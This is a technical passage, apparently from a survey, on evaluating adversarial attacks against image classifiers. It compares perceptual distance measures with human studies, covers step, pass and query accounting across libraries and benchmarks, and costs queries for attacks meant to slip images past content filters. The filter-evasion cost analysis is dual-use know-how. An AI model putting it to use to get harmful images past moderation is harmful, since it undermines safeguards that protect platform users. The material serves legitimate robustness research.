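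On the panda image, FGSM noise became noticeable at an L1 distance of 1,068,581, which is almost exactly 4 levels for each of the 268,203 values, while the uniform change became noticeable at 9.5 levels. Each perturbation changes practically every value by the same amount, so at equal strength the two would be the same size under any norm. The difference in visibility must come from the pattern. The uniform change mostly moves neighbouring pixels together, while FGSM moves them up and down in a fine, irregular texture.

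These numbers shouldn't be used as general thresholds, because the study used only three photographs and the participants knew the original. Each key press also replaced one picture with another, which could make changes easier to see, as in a flicker test. But this happened in all ten directions, so it can't easily explain why people were so much more sensitive to some than to others.

### How far each measure is from perception

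Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, used the same data to put a number on the mismatch. For a distance measure d and an original image x, they defined the condition number

κ(d) = (largest distance of a just-noticeable change) / (smallest distance of a just-noticeable change)

where both distances are under d and the comparison covers all directions of change. A measure that matched perception perfectly would have a κ of 1. A κ of 10 means that people just notice one change at ten times the distance at which they just notice another. Since the experiment covered only ten directions, the true κ can only be larger than the estimate, apart from errors in measuring the thresholds.

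| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L∞ | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| L2 between network features | 512 | 683 | 381 |

SSIM scores how similar two images are. The last row gives the distance between the internal values that Inception V3 computes for the two images.

In the 2019 analysis, the L3 norm gave the most consistent distances for just-noticeable changes, although they still varied a lot. This is because norms differ in how they weigh the strength of a change against the number of changed values. Going from 288 changed values to the whole image, L2 stays constant if the strength per value falls by a factor of 30, L3 if it falls by a factor of 10, and L∞ if it doesn't fall at all. For the panda, the observed factor was between 3 and 14, depending on which scattered and whole-image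 changes are compared. L3 is therefore a reasonable compromise for this set of directions. In the 2020 tables, it has the lowest κ for the macaw and the cat, but L∞ does better for the panda. The tables include only four norms, so one between L3 and L∞ might do better.

The very large values of κ overstate the problem for most comparisons of attacks. L2's value of 142.6 for the panda appears to come from comparing the uniform change with a change to a single colour value, which roughly half the participants never noticed. SSIM does badly for a similar reason, because it averages over the whole image and a single changed value hardly affects it. Few researchers would expect a common threshold to be fair to both a one-value attack and one that changes the whole image. Among changes to the whole image, the L2 ratio was 4.2 for the macaw and 2.4 for the panda. Ratios of this size can still reverse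 a ranking when attacks differ by less than a factor of two.

A fixed budget can allow visible perturbations and exclude invisible ones. The popular L∞ budget of 8 levels allows the FGSM perturbation of the panda, which participants noticed at 4. It excludes a change to an 8×12 rectangle on the cat that made Inception V3 label the picture "lynx" at 20 levels, though people noticed nothing until 35. Any strength from 20 to 34 therefore fools the classifier without the typical observer seeing it, but exceeds the budget. Sen and colleagues conclude that there may be no single value of ε that is right for all directions.

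### Similar images far apart and different images close together

A year earlier, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) had reached a related conclusion in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* by asking people what they saw in an image instead of whether it had changed. They examined whether a small norm is necessary or sufficient for two images to look similar.

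Two images can look almost the same and still have a large distance between them, because a slight shift or rotation gives nearly every pixel a new value. In two shifted or rotated CIFAR-10 images that fooled a classifier, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed. The L∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1, and the L2 distance was at least 15.83, about nine times the distance from changing every value by 8 levels out of 255.

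To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people for three studies, one each for L0, L2 and L∞. Each participant labelled 25 small images, which were either unmodified, modified to fool only a classifier, or modified to mislead people as well. The two kinds of modified image were at about the same distance from the originals. For L2, they used nearly the same attack for both kinds, starting one from an image with high SSIM to the original and the other from an image with low SSIM, and held the distance at 6 throughout.

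| Images and distance | Unmodified | Meant to fool only the classifier | Meant to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, under 5% of pixels changed on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The figures are the percentages of images that people labeled correctly. A team member had edited the digits by hand, adding or erasing a few strokes so that they looked like other digits, which explains the 3% accuracy. The photographs are better evidence about attack noise because an algorithm made both versions. At the same L2 distance, one version left people almost as accurate as before, while the other caused mistakes on 43% of the images.

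However, these distances are large enough that people would probably have noticed most of the changes in both versions. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is 25.5 levels, about three times the popular budget, and an L2 distance of 6 is more than three times the distance produced by changing every pixel value by 8 levels. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller budgets might make it impossible to mislead people. Their studies therefore show that changes with the same norm can impair recognition by different amounts, but Sen's experiment is better evidence about changes close to the perceptibility threshold.

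In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal surveyed people to compare the success of several attacks on face photographs with how visible the attacks were. No attack succeeded every time while escaping human detection. Visibility did not rise in proportion to the L2 norm or other measures. Equal distances would still mean equal visibility if visibility rose with distance along the same curve for every attack. But Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues also found that the measures failed to capture visibility fully, and that attacks which used their entire budget on every image were much more perceptible than the others. Two attacks with the same ε may therefore differ in visibility because one stops early. A researcher can correct for this by reporting the distance each attack reached, but the perturbations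 would still differ in pattern.

### SSIM and LPIPS

Since norms ignore the arrangement of changes, an obvious alternative is a measure that takes it into account. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small windows of the two images. For windows x and y it is

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] · [(2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)] · [(σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃)]

where μ is the mean brightness of a window, σ its standard deviation, σₓᵧ the covariance between the two windows, and the C's are small constants that prevent division by zero. The three factors compare brightness, contrast and structure. Identical windows score 1, and the score for a whole image is the average over its windows.

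For example, in a smooth window with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 4, adding 8 levels to every value changes only the mean, and SSIM falls to 0.997 with the usual constants. Adding 8 to a random half of the values and subtracting 8 from the rest gives the same distance under every norm, but SSIM falls to about 0.59. SSIM therefore distinguishes a smooth shift from noise, as people do.

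LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects, such as AlexNet, and takes the difference between the network's internal values for the two at several layers. It combines these differences using weights learned from human judgments of similarity. A higher score means the images are less alike.

Researchers have tested these measures against human judgments in two different ways. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) used actual adversarial examples in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. They ran six gradient-based attacks, including FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, at five strengths on each of twelve photographs. Eighteen observers compared each of the 360 results side by side with its original and rated it from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

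*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) used a public collection of image triples, each with an original and two distorted versions. People had chosen which version looked closer to the original, and a measure's score reflects how closely its results matched their choices. The distortions came from ordinary image processing and from networks for tasks such as sharpening or colouring images, so they weren't adversarial.

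| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings of attacked images | Agreement with choices between distorted images | The same, where all judges agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.958 | 63.2% | 79.7% |
| L∞ | 0.645 | – | – |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | – | 69.8% | 92.4% |
| MAD | 0.973 | – | – |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the measure ranked the images exactly as the ratings did. MAD ("most apparent distortion"), a measure from image-quality research, was the best of the fifteen that Fezza and colleagues tested against the norms.

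LPIPS was clearly better than L2 and SSIM at predicting people's choices between distorted images, but it had the advantage of having been trained on judgments from the same collection. Choosing between distorted images is also a little different from detecting a change, since both versions may differ visibly from the original. SSIM did no better than L2 on the full collection and slightly worse on attacked images, so these results give little reason to replace L2 with SSIM.

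Fezza and colleagues conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable for adversarial examples, although they call L2 acceptable. L2 did better in their data than this suggests. Its rank correlation was higher than that of thirteen of the fifteen alternatives and equal to that of PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio). PSNR is a logarithmic form of L2 when all images have the same size, so the two must rank images identically. L∞, the norm used for most published budgets, did far worse than any other measure, probably because it depends only on the largest change. Some of the six attacks change a few values a lot, while others change nearly all values by the same amount.

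### Attacks on the similarity measures

A measure based on a neural network may also be open to attack itself. Ghildyal and Liu selected the 12,227 triples on which all human judges had agreed and added faint noise to the version people found closer to the original, trying to make the measure rate the other version as closer. PGD, which could change each value by at most 3.8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, reversed the choice of LPIPS with AlexNet in 78% of the cases where it had initially agreed with people. The figure was 54% for SSIM and 24% for L2. Changing a single pixel reversed LPIPS's choice in 82% of cases.

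An attacker can fool a measure without knowing which one a researcher will use. Ghildyal and Liu also fooled the AlexNet version of LPIPS by slightly warping images and then adding PGD noise, and they tested those images on other measures. With twenty steps of PGD, the images reversed 43% of the correct choices made by a version of LPIPS built on another network, 26% of those made by SSIM and 12% of those made by L2.

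Ghildyal and Liu judged the noise imperceptible from its average size and their own inspection, without testing observers. Their judgment is probably right for most of the images, because the PGD noise that fooled LPIPS typically had a root mean square size of only 1.3 levels. But the upper limit of 3.8 levels is close to the 4 levels at which people noticed FGSM noise on the panda.

These attacks make a measure overstate a difference that people can hardly see. Understating a visible difference would be a more serious error for a perceptibility threshold, because an attack could then make obvious changes and still pass. Sharif and colleagues found examples of this for SSIM. Two pictures of different animals had an SSIM of 0.89, while one of those pictures had an SSIM of only 0.77 with a noisy copy of itself. A portrait with another actor's face swapped in scored 0.95. Laidlaw and colleagues,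 among others, have used LPIPS instead of a norm to limit attacks. An attack that searches for the most damaging image within such a limit may well find images where LPIPS understates the visible change, so observers would need to check the results.

Network-based measures also respond differently to adversarial noise than to other changes. In Sen's experiment, the just-noticeable version of the macaw under PGD had a feature distance of 13.6, against 1.8 for scattered red values. People found the two equally visible, but the PGD noise was optimized to disturb the network that supplied the features. A feature-distance threshold would therefore be much too strict for PGD compared with the scattered change. This effect may be weaker if the attack targets a different network from the one used for the measure, but the transfer results suggest that it wouldn't disappear.

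### When a norm is good enough

Even if most of this evidence is right, norms have practical advantages. An L2 or L∞ distance depends only on the two images, while an LPIPS score also depends on the choice of network and its learned weights. PGD can also enforce an L∞ budget by clipping each value, but no comparably simple operation brings an image back within an LPIPS limit. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) defend norms similarly in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, calling them a good compromise between simplicity, mathematical convenience and practical use.

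A norm can also be fair to two particular attacks without matching perception in general, as long as their noise becomes visible at about the same distance on the same images. This is most likely if both attacks spread fine noise over the whole picture, with changes of similar size in most places. The ratings collected by Fezza and colleagues support this for L2, since all six attacks they tested follow the classifier's gradient and ranking the results by L2 gave nearly the same order as observers did. It is probably safe to compare two variants of PGD that differ only in step size, but it isn't safe to compare an attack on a few pixels with one on the whole image, or noise with a smooth change of colour.

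Despite its good result, L2 is less reliable for deciding which of two faint perturbations is visible than for showing that one attack's images are much worse than another's. The 360 images ranged from invisible noise to severe damage, and almost any sensible measure would put those extremes in the right order. After Fezza and colleagues fitted a curve to predict ratings from each measure, the typical error was 0.36 points for PSNR and 0.53 for L2, while "imperceptible" and "perceptible, but not annoying" are only one point apart.

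Current papers often report several measures to compensate for the weaknesses of each. Tao and colleagues developed iterative attacks in which the step size for each value can only shrink during the run. To set one parameter of the step size, they weighed the attack's success rate against seven measures: average L∞ distance, average L2 distance, PSNR, SSIM, multi-scale SSIM, LPIPS, and FID, which compares the statistics of two collections of images. They found that five of the measures improved markedly as the parameter increased, while FID and the average L∞ distance did not. They conclude that researchers need a range of measures to assess imperceptibility.

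However, the seven measures are not independent. L2 and PSNR contain nearly the same information, and Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues found the measures in their survey so highly correlated that reporting several might be unnecessary. Agreement between measures may only mean that they share the same errors. Tao and colleagues used the seven measures only to choose the parameter. For their main comparisons of image attacks, they gave every attack an L∞ budget of 16 levels and ten steps, and they used example pictures to support the claim that the noise is imperceptible. In Sen's experiment, people noticed FGSM noise on the panda image at a quarter of that budget.

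A small test with human observers would be more informative than another automatic score. Researchers could scale each attack's perturbation up and down on a few images and measure the size at which people first notice it. If these thresholds are about equal for two attacks in the chosen norm, a common limit is fair to both. Otherwise, researchers can set a separate limit for each attack so that people detect both at the same rate.

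Using the panda figures, suppose people notice attack A's noise at 4 levels and attack B's smoother changes at 9.5, and that A needs 5 levels to fool a classifier while B needs 7. With a common L∞ limit of 6 levels, A succeeds and B fails. A limit based on visibility would reverse this result, because A needs a change 25% above its visibility threshold and B needs one 26% below its own. Raising the common limit to 8 would let both attacks succeed, but A would still appear better because its distance is smaller, even though people see its noise more easily.

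## What a step and a query count, and what they leave out

Researchers use three units to measure how much work an attack needs to get below a fixed distance limit. A step is one update of the candidate image in the attack's loop. A pass is one forward or backward computation through the model. A query is one image submitted to a black-box model. An attack's designer decides what each step includes, so a step of one attack can take nearly a hundred times as much computation as a step of another.

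### Passes in a white-box step

One step of PGD takes one forward and one backward pass. Twenty steps take 40 passes, and usually one more forward pass to check whether the model misclassifies the final image. A restart repeats the run from a new random point. Mądry and colleagues used twenty runs of 100 steps on handwritten digits, which takes about 4,000 passes per image, although a paper could fairly call this attack "100-step PGD".

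The Carlini and Wagner attack hides more work. Like the method of Szegedy and colleagues, it minimises a weighted sum:

distance + c × loss

where the loss is positive as long as the model gives the right label. If c is too small, the attack ends at a nearby image that the model still classifies correctly. If c is too large, it ends farther away than necessary. Nobody knows the right value in advance, so the attack repeats the whole minimisation with different weights and narrows the range each time. According to Cinà and colleagues, most implementations use 10,000 steps by default and several runs to find c. Ten weights with 10,000 steps each would take 200,000 passes. An implementation that abandons unpromising runs early needs fewer, and Brendel and colleagues recorded 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes.

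A single step may also compute more than one gradient. The Carlini and Wagner loss uses the difference between the model's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. Code can compute the gradient of this difference directly, or compute the gradient of each score and then subtract. Both methods give the same result, but the second takes an extra backward pass at every step. Cinà and colleagues found library code that uses the second method.

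The table shows how many steps 2,000 passes would allow in each case.

| What the attack does | Passes per step | Steps within 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| One run, one gradient per step | 2 | 1,000 |
| One run, two gradients per step | 3 | 666 |
| Five random starts, one gradient per step | 2 | 200 per start |
| Ten penalty weights, one gradient per step | 2 | 100 per weight |
| Ten penalty weights, two gradients per step | 3 | 66 per weight |

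### Queries in a label-only step

Papers define a "step" of the Boundary Attack differently. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes a step as one proposal, which takes one query whether or not the attack accepts it. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) counts n + 1 queries per step. The first n test random points around the current image to decide how far to move, and the last checks the move. A run of 10,000 steps could therefore take 10,000 queries or many times that number.

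Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJump to use the information that the Boundary Attack discards when it rejects a proposal. Like the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump starts from a misclassified image and uses only the model's output labels.

1. A binary search between the original and the current image finds a point that is just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
2. The attack draws B = 100√t random directions u₁, u₂, …, moves the image a tiny distance δ in each direction, and submits all the results. It records φ = +1 for a wrong label and φ = −1 for the right one.
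3. It averages the directions, each multiplied by its answer: v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δuᵢ) uᵢ. This estimates the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region. In practice the attack first subtracts the average answer from each φ, which makes the estimate less noisy.
4. It moves along v, starting with a large step size and halving it until the model misclassifies the new image. Each attempt takes one query.

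The binary search stops at a precision that depends on the number of values in the image. In the L2 version, the search takes 18 queries for a 32×32 colour image and 26 for a 224×224 one. The first step on the small image therefore takes at least 18 + 100 + 1 = 119 queries, and the 25th at least 519. On that image, 1,000 queries allow at most 5 steps, 5,000 allow 16, and 20,000 allow 43.

After 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 0.56 against a ResNet classifier, while the Boundary Attack was at 2.78. If each proposal counts as a step, the Boundary Attack had taken up to 1,000 steps and HopSkipJump about five. Counting steps would greatly exaggerate HopSkipJump's advantage, so the fivefold difference in distance at the same number of queries is a fairer measure.

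Debenedetti and colleagues break the steps of five label-only attacks into two operations. A check uses one query to test whether an image has a wrong label. A distance measurement uses a binary search to find how far the boundary is in a given direction, which takes about ten queries for a precision of one thousandth. In the table, n is the number of random directions or points tried in a step, and m is the average number of step-size searches. The last column assumes n = 100, m = 3 and ten queries per measurement for every attack, although the attacks' actual settings differ.

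| Attack | One step | Queries per step |
|---|---|---|
| RayS | 1 check and 1 measurement | 11 |
| Boundary Attack | n + 1 checks | 101 |
| HopSkipJump | n checks and 2 measurements | 120 |
| Sign-OPT | n checks and m + 1 measurements | 140 |
| OPT | n + m + 1 measurements | 1,040 |

A step of OPT takes many queries because it measures the distance to the boundary in every random direction, while HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT only check which side of the boundary each point is on. When Debenedetti and colleagues ran L2 attacks on ResNet-50, OPT used 98% of its queries to measure distances. HopSkipJump used 93% for these checks, most of them to estimate a direction.

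### How AttackBench counts passes

A benchmark can avoid these differences by counting passes through the model instead of relying on each attack's definition of a step. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, puts the model in a wrapper that the attack can use like any other model, so the attack's code doesn't need to change. The wrapper counts forward and backward passes separately for each image, even when the attack processes many images at once.

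When the total for an image reaches 2,000, the wrapper has to stop the attack without crashing it, so it returns the correct label on every later forward pass and a zero gradient on every later backward pass. The attack's loop may keep running, but it can no longer make progress. The wrapper also saves the misclassified image closest to the original so far, because some implementations return the last image they tried even if they found a closer one earlier.

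Cinà and colleagues chose 2,000 passes because this equals the 1,000 steps common in earlier papers if each step takes one forward and one backward pass. The benchmark splits PGD's steps across ten runs on each image to search for the smallest distance budget at which the attack succeeds. It doubles the budget after a failure or halves it after a success until it has both a budget that works and one that doesn't, then narrows the gap by binary search. The recorded counts, 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, fit ten runs of about 100 steps. Even single-step FGSM uses about 40 forward and 20 backward passes.

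Restarts use up the allowed passes especially quickly in this design. APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size. The original code starts it from one random point, while the version in ART, a software library of attacks and defences, starts from five by default. ART's version therefore uses more passes on each budget and reaches the cap before it has tried the smaller ones, and its score for L1 attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9 to 26. With unlimited time, ART's APGD is not necessarily a worse attack. Cinà and colleagues also had to shorten the Carlini and Wagner attack to fit its search for c into 2,000 passes, so their result is for a much shorter attack than most libraries run by default.

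A low count can also mean that an attack isn't working, so pass counts are only informative together with success rates. The APGD code in the library TorchAttacks made one forward pass per image and no backward passes when it received images in batches of 128. Its success rate on an undefended CIFAR-10 model was 5.2%, presumably just the images that the model already got wrong. In a test with one image at a time, APGD ran normally and used about 800 forward and 800 backward passes.

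### The same attack in different libraries

DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current image and moves to the nearest point where the label would change. In their L2 summary, Cinà and colleagues list averages over five CIFAR-10 models of 256 forward and 255 backward passes for the version in the Foolbox library, and 269 forward and 1,341 backward passes for the one in ART. The results for the individual models look quite different. Each cell gives forward and backward passes per image, followed by the running time.

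| CIFAR-10 model | Foolbox | ART | DeepFool's original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 81 + 80, 21.2 s | 334 + 1,666, 296.9 s | 4 + 24, 32.9 s |
| Certified defence | 998 + 997, 3.3 s | 334 + 1,666, 29.0 s | 7 + 51, 8.1 s |
| Adversarially trained, for unseen attacks | 91 + 90, 3.4 s | 334 + 1,666, 66.7 s | 4 + 24, 20.0 s |
| Obfuscated gradients | 51 + 50, 2.3 s | 12 + 63, 1.7 s | 4 + 20, 19.4 s |
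| Adversarially trained, with augmented data | 57 + 56, 15.7 s | 329 + 1,643, 317.8 s | 3 + 19, 24.6 s |

Foolbox averaged 256 forward passes across the five models, but it used fewer than 100 on four of them and nearly reached the cap on the fifth. ART's 334 forward and 1,666 backward passes add up to exactly 2,000, so on three models practically every image must have reached the cap. The attack computed about five gradients per forward pass in ART, while in Foolbox it ran nearly equal numbers of forward and backward passes.

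More passes didn't lead to better results. On the undefended model, ART's version of DeepFool used 2,000 passes and found a misclassified image for 78.1% of the test images. Foolbox's version used 161 passes and found one for all of them, while the original code used 28 and found one for 96.3%. The original code and Foolbox's version also got the same score for their distances. A comparison between attacks should state which implementation it used, because the implementation can affect the result more than the choice of attack.

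### Passes and running time

Using fewer passes doesn't always make an attack faster. On the undefended model, DeepFool's original code used less than a fifth as many passes as Foolbox's version but took 50% longer. Foolbox's version used twelve times as many passes on the model with the certified defence as on the undefended one, yet finished in less than a sixth of the time, probably because each pass through that model is much faster. AttackBench's summary table lists the average number of passes over five models next to the time on the slowest one, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the time per pass.

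With L2 PGD, libraries can be compared at an almost constant number of passes, because all four versions in the table used between 1,980 and 1,990 passes per image on both models.

| Library | Time on the model with augmented data | Time on the model with the certified defence |
|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 274 s | 3.0 s |
| Foolbox | 729 s | 61.6 s |
| ART | 765 s | 50.4 s |
| TorchAttacks | 812 s | 53.4 s |

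AdvLib was about three times as fast as TorchAttacks on one model and 18 times as fast on the other. One likely reason is that only AdvLib lets each image in a batch have its own distance budget. The benchmark's search soon assigns different budgets to different images, so the other libraries probably can't process a whole batch together. A separate test supports this explanation. With one image at a time, AdvLib's L∞ PGD and Foolbox's L∞ BIM, a very similar attack, took 10.0 and 10.2 seconds, compared with 282 and 692 seconds in batches of 128.

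Adding forward and backward passes together assumes that they take the same time. The running times suggest that this is nearly right for these models. On the model with augmented data, an attack called FAB took 288 seconds with 360 forward and 1,619 backward passes. DDN, from the same library, took 280 seconds with 999 of each. If the attacks' own calculations took negligible time, a backward pass was about 12% slower than a forward pass.

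Passes are the better unit for comparing methods because the count doesn't depend on the graphics card, the size of the model or how well the code handles batches. Running time matters more to someone choosing a tool, and it includes the attack's own calculations, which a count of passes leaves out. In one extreme case on the model with the certified defence, ART's L∞ version of the Carlini and Wagner attack took 392 seconds and AdvLib's version of FAB took 4 seconds, although they used about the same number of passes (1,947 and 1,989).

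The number of queries also doesn't determine how long a black-box attack takes. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time. At that rate, the 1.2 million queries that the Boundary Attack made on ResNet-50 would take about 11 hours. Waiting for answers can take even longer, because the Boundary Attack needs the result of one proposal before it can make the next. If each answer takes 0.2 seconds, 1,000 queries in a row take 200 seconds. HopSkipJump can submit all the random directions of a step together, so if the service accepts many images at once, its first five steps on a small image need only about 100 rounds of waiting, or 20 seconds.

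### Work that the query total leaves out

A query total counts only queries to the target model. Some attackers first build their own substitute model that resembles the target, then run a white-box attack on it, hoping the result also fools the target. *HopSkipJumpAttack* describes several versions of this idea, including the Biased Boundary Attack, which uses a substitute's gradient to make better proposals and so needs far fewer queries. A pure substitute attack might submit a single image to the target. It would rank above every attack in the previous tables by query count, even if the attacker had run thousands of passes on several substitutes to make that image.

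Training the substitute can take much more computation than attacking it. Training on 50,000 images for 100 epochs takes 5 million forward and 5 million backward passes, as many as AttackBench would allow for attacks on 5,000 images. The attacker may also have used the target to label the training images. If this took 100,000 queries, it would add 10 queries per attacked image if the attacker goes on to attack 10,000 images, but 10,000 per image if they attack only ten. A fair comparison has to report the training passes and labelling queries separately, along with the number of attacked images they are divided among.

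Chen and colleagues point out that good substitute models can also require access to part of the target's training data, which counts of passes or queries cannot measure.

Step and query counts also leave out tuning. An attack's designers may try many step sizes on the test model and report only the run with the best setting. In one of their comparisons, Debenedetti and colleagues tried three values of a parameter and reported the one that worked best. They disclose this, but the published query count covers only one of the three runs. An attacker who had to find the value on the target itself would need the queries for all three. Tuning on another model would use no queries to the target, but the setting might not be the best one for it. Cinà and colleagues avoid tuning for each model by using every implementation's default settings. This puts attacks with poorly chosen defaults at a disadvantage,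 and the work that went into finding good defaults still isn't counted.

Queries in an experiment may also be impossible in practice. Most image services accept only whole-number pixel values, but many attacks search for the boundary using differences much smaller than one level. Debenedetti and colleagues had to limit RayS, an L∞ attack, to a precision of one level when they ran it on a commercial detector of sexual images. It needed 172 queries that the detector classified as sexual to reach a median distance of 32 levels. Without this restriction, RayS had reached 8 levels on ResNet-50 with 244 queries that returned the original label. The models and images were different, so rounding may not explain the whole gap, but a query count from an unrestricted test can understate the number needed in practice.

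Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that attack evaluations usually assume unlimited access to the model, while in a real system queries are a kind of reconnaissance that the defender can see and react to. One of their examples is an attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. A nurse or doctor attempting it would first need access to the detection software, which is suspicious in itself, and would then have to submit many strange requests without anyone noticing.

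The usual argument for generous limits is that a defence shouldn't count as secure merely because the tester stopped early. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* quotes an influential earlier paper in which Athalye and colleagues considered it pointless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations. This is a good argument when attackers run the model on their own computers, where nobody can watch them and another thousand steps take little extra computation, but it is much weaker for queries to someone else's service. AttackBench's limit of 2,000 passes gives attacks equal conditions, but a real attacker might not get that many queries to a monitored service.

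### When some queries cost more than others

A total also treats all queries as equal, which Debenedetti and colleagues dispute for systems that filter out harmful material. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a social network's filter has to submit many versions of it. The network simply publishes a version that the filter accepts, but it may restrict or close the account if the filter rejects one. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query flagged if the model puts it in a class that the system blocks. This depends only on the model's answer, so a photograph of a puppy counts as flagged if the filter wrongly rejects it.

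With c₀ as the cost of an unflagged query and c₁ as the cost of a flagged one, the total is

cost = unflagged queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c₁

In the paper's formula, every query has a base cost, c₀, and flagged queries also have a surcharge, so a flagged query's total cost, c₁, is c₀ plus the surcharge. Suppose attack A needs 10,000 queries, of which 4,000 are flagged, and attack B needs 20,000, of which 1,000 are flagged.

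| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged queries | 6,000 | 19,000 |
| Flagged queries | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost if c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost if c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 10 | 46,000 | 29,000 |

If flagged and unflagged queries cost the same, A costs half as much as B. If a flagged query costs ten times as much as an unflagged one, B is cheaper by more than a third. The two attacks cost the same when 6,000 + 4,000r = 19,000 + 1,000r, where r is the ratio c₁/c₀, so the ranking changes at about r = 4.3. A researcher who knows only the total number of queries for each attack can't tell which is cheaper unless r = 1.

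Debenedetti and colleagues measured both numbers for existing attacks, using ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 classifier. This classifier doesn't filter anything, so they counted a query as flagged if it returned the label the attacker wanted to avoid. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10, equivalent to changing every value by about 6.6 levels. The figures in the last column are approximate because they are calculated from medians.

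| Attack | All queries | Flagged | Cost if flagged queries cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) | 10,300 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) | 16,600 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) | 39,100 |
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) | 54,500 |

The order is the same in every column. The attacks with fewer queries also had fewer flagged ones, so no ratio above 1 could reverse the ranking of these four, though the ratio does change the gaps between them. OPT needed 2.1 times as many queries as the Boundary Attack, but its weighted total was only 1.4 times as large at a ratio of 10, because so many of the Boundary Attack's queries were flagged. The total number of queries is therefore a reasonable guide to the order for attacks that follow the usual pattern. It can fail when designers try to reduce flagged queries by making more unflagged ones. One L2 attack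 that Debenedetti and colleagues designed this way made 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flagged queries than HopSkipJump but 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. They estimate that such attacks are worthwhile only if avoiding one flagged query is worth making about a thousand unflagged ones.

Although the formula includes a cost for unflagged queries, the 2023 paper often sets it to zero to simplify the comparison. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object to this and propose a framework for any cost ratio. They set the price of an ordinary query to 1 and that of an expensive one to c*:

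total cost = expensive queries × c* + other queries

Traditional query counts are the special case c* = 1. Counting only flagged queries corresponds to an infinite c*, since any finite number of ordinary queries is then negligible. Between these extremes, the ranking of two attacks can depend on c*, as the example of A and B shows.

Salmani and colleagues use the social network X to show that unflagged queries can matter too. An account there can make up to 2,400 posts a day, and X suspends it after about 5 to 10 violations. If the limit is 10, an attack with half its queries flagged loses an account after about 20 posts. In their second example, an attack makes a million unflagged queries and 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries get 10 accounts suspended, while the unflagged queries require about 400 accounts if the attacker opens a new one whenever an account reaches its daily limit.

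These figures imply that c* is 240, because a flagged query uses up a tenth of an account and an unflagged one 1/2,400. At this ratio, attack A would use up about 400 accounts and attack B about 108. But the daily limit only forces attackers to open new accounts if they are in a hurry. If they are willing to wait until the next day, unflagged queries take time instead of accounts, and the ratio in accounts becomes much larger. The attack that takes fewer resources could therefore differ between two attackers on the same platform. Debenedetti and colleagues accordingly recommend that papers report the total and the number of flagged queries separately, so that readers can apply their own ratio.

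Both formulas also give every flagged query the same weight. If a platform suspends an account after ten violations, the attacker loses nothing for the first nine and the whole account on the tenth. Counting each flagged query as a tenth of an account works well for an attack with thousands of them, but is misleading for one with only eight.

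## Comparing attacks with the number of steps or queries fixed

If every attack gets the same number of passes or queries, researchers can compare attacks by how close their adversarial images are to the originals. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Roli and colleagues, 2021) compares white-box attacks this way, with a limit of 1,000 forward passes per run. It reports median distances for every attack on the same test images and the same seven networks, four for handwritten digits and three for CIFAR-10.

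A common limit still favours some attacks over others. The Carlini and Wagner attack tried nine penalty weights with up to 250 steps each, so 1,000 passes cover only about four of the weights unless some runs end early. Pintor and colleagues also counted only forward passes, which favours attacks that compute many gradients. FAB, for example, computes a gradient for every class and took 84 milliseconds per forward pass on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, compared with 24 for DDN, an L2 attack that adjusts its distance budget as it runs.

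### The closest image and the median distance

As in AttackBench, the result of a run should be the misclassified image closest to the original, not the last one. The two can differ in FMN (fast minimum-norm), the attack that Pintor and colleagues introduced.

1. It estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score by the size of the gradient. It sets ε to this distance.
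2. It moves the image along the gradient and projects it back within ε.
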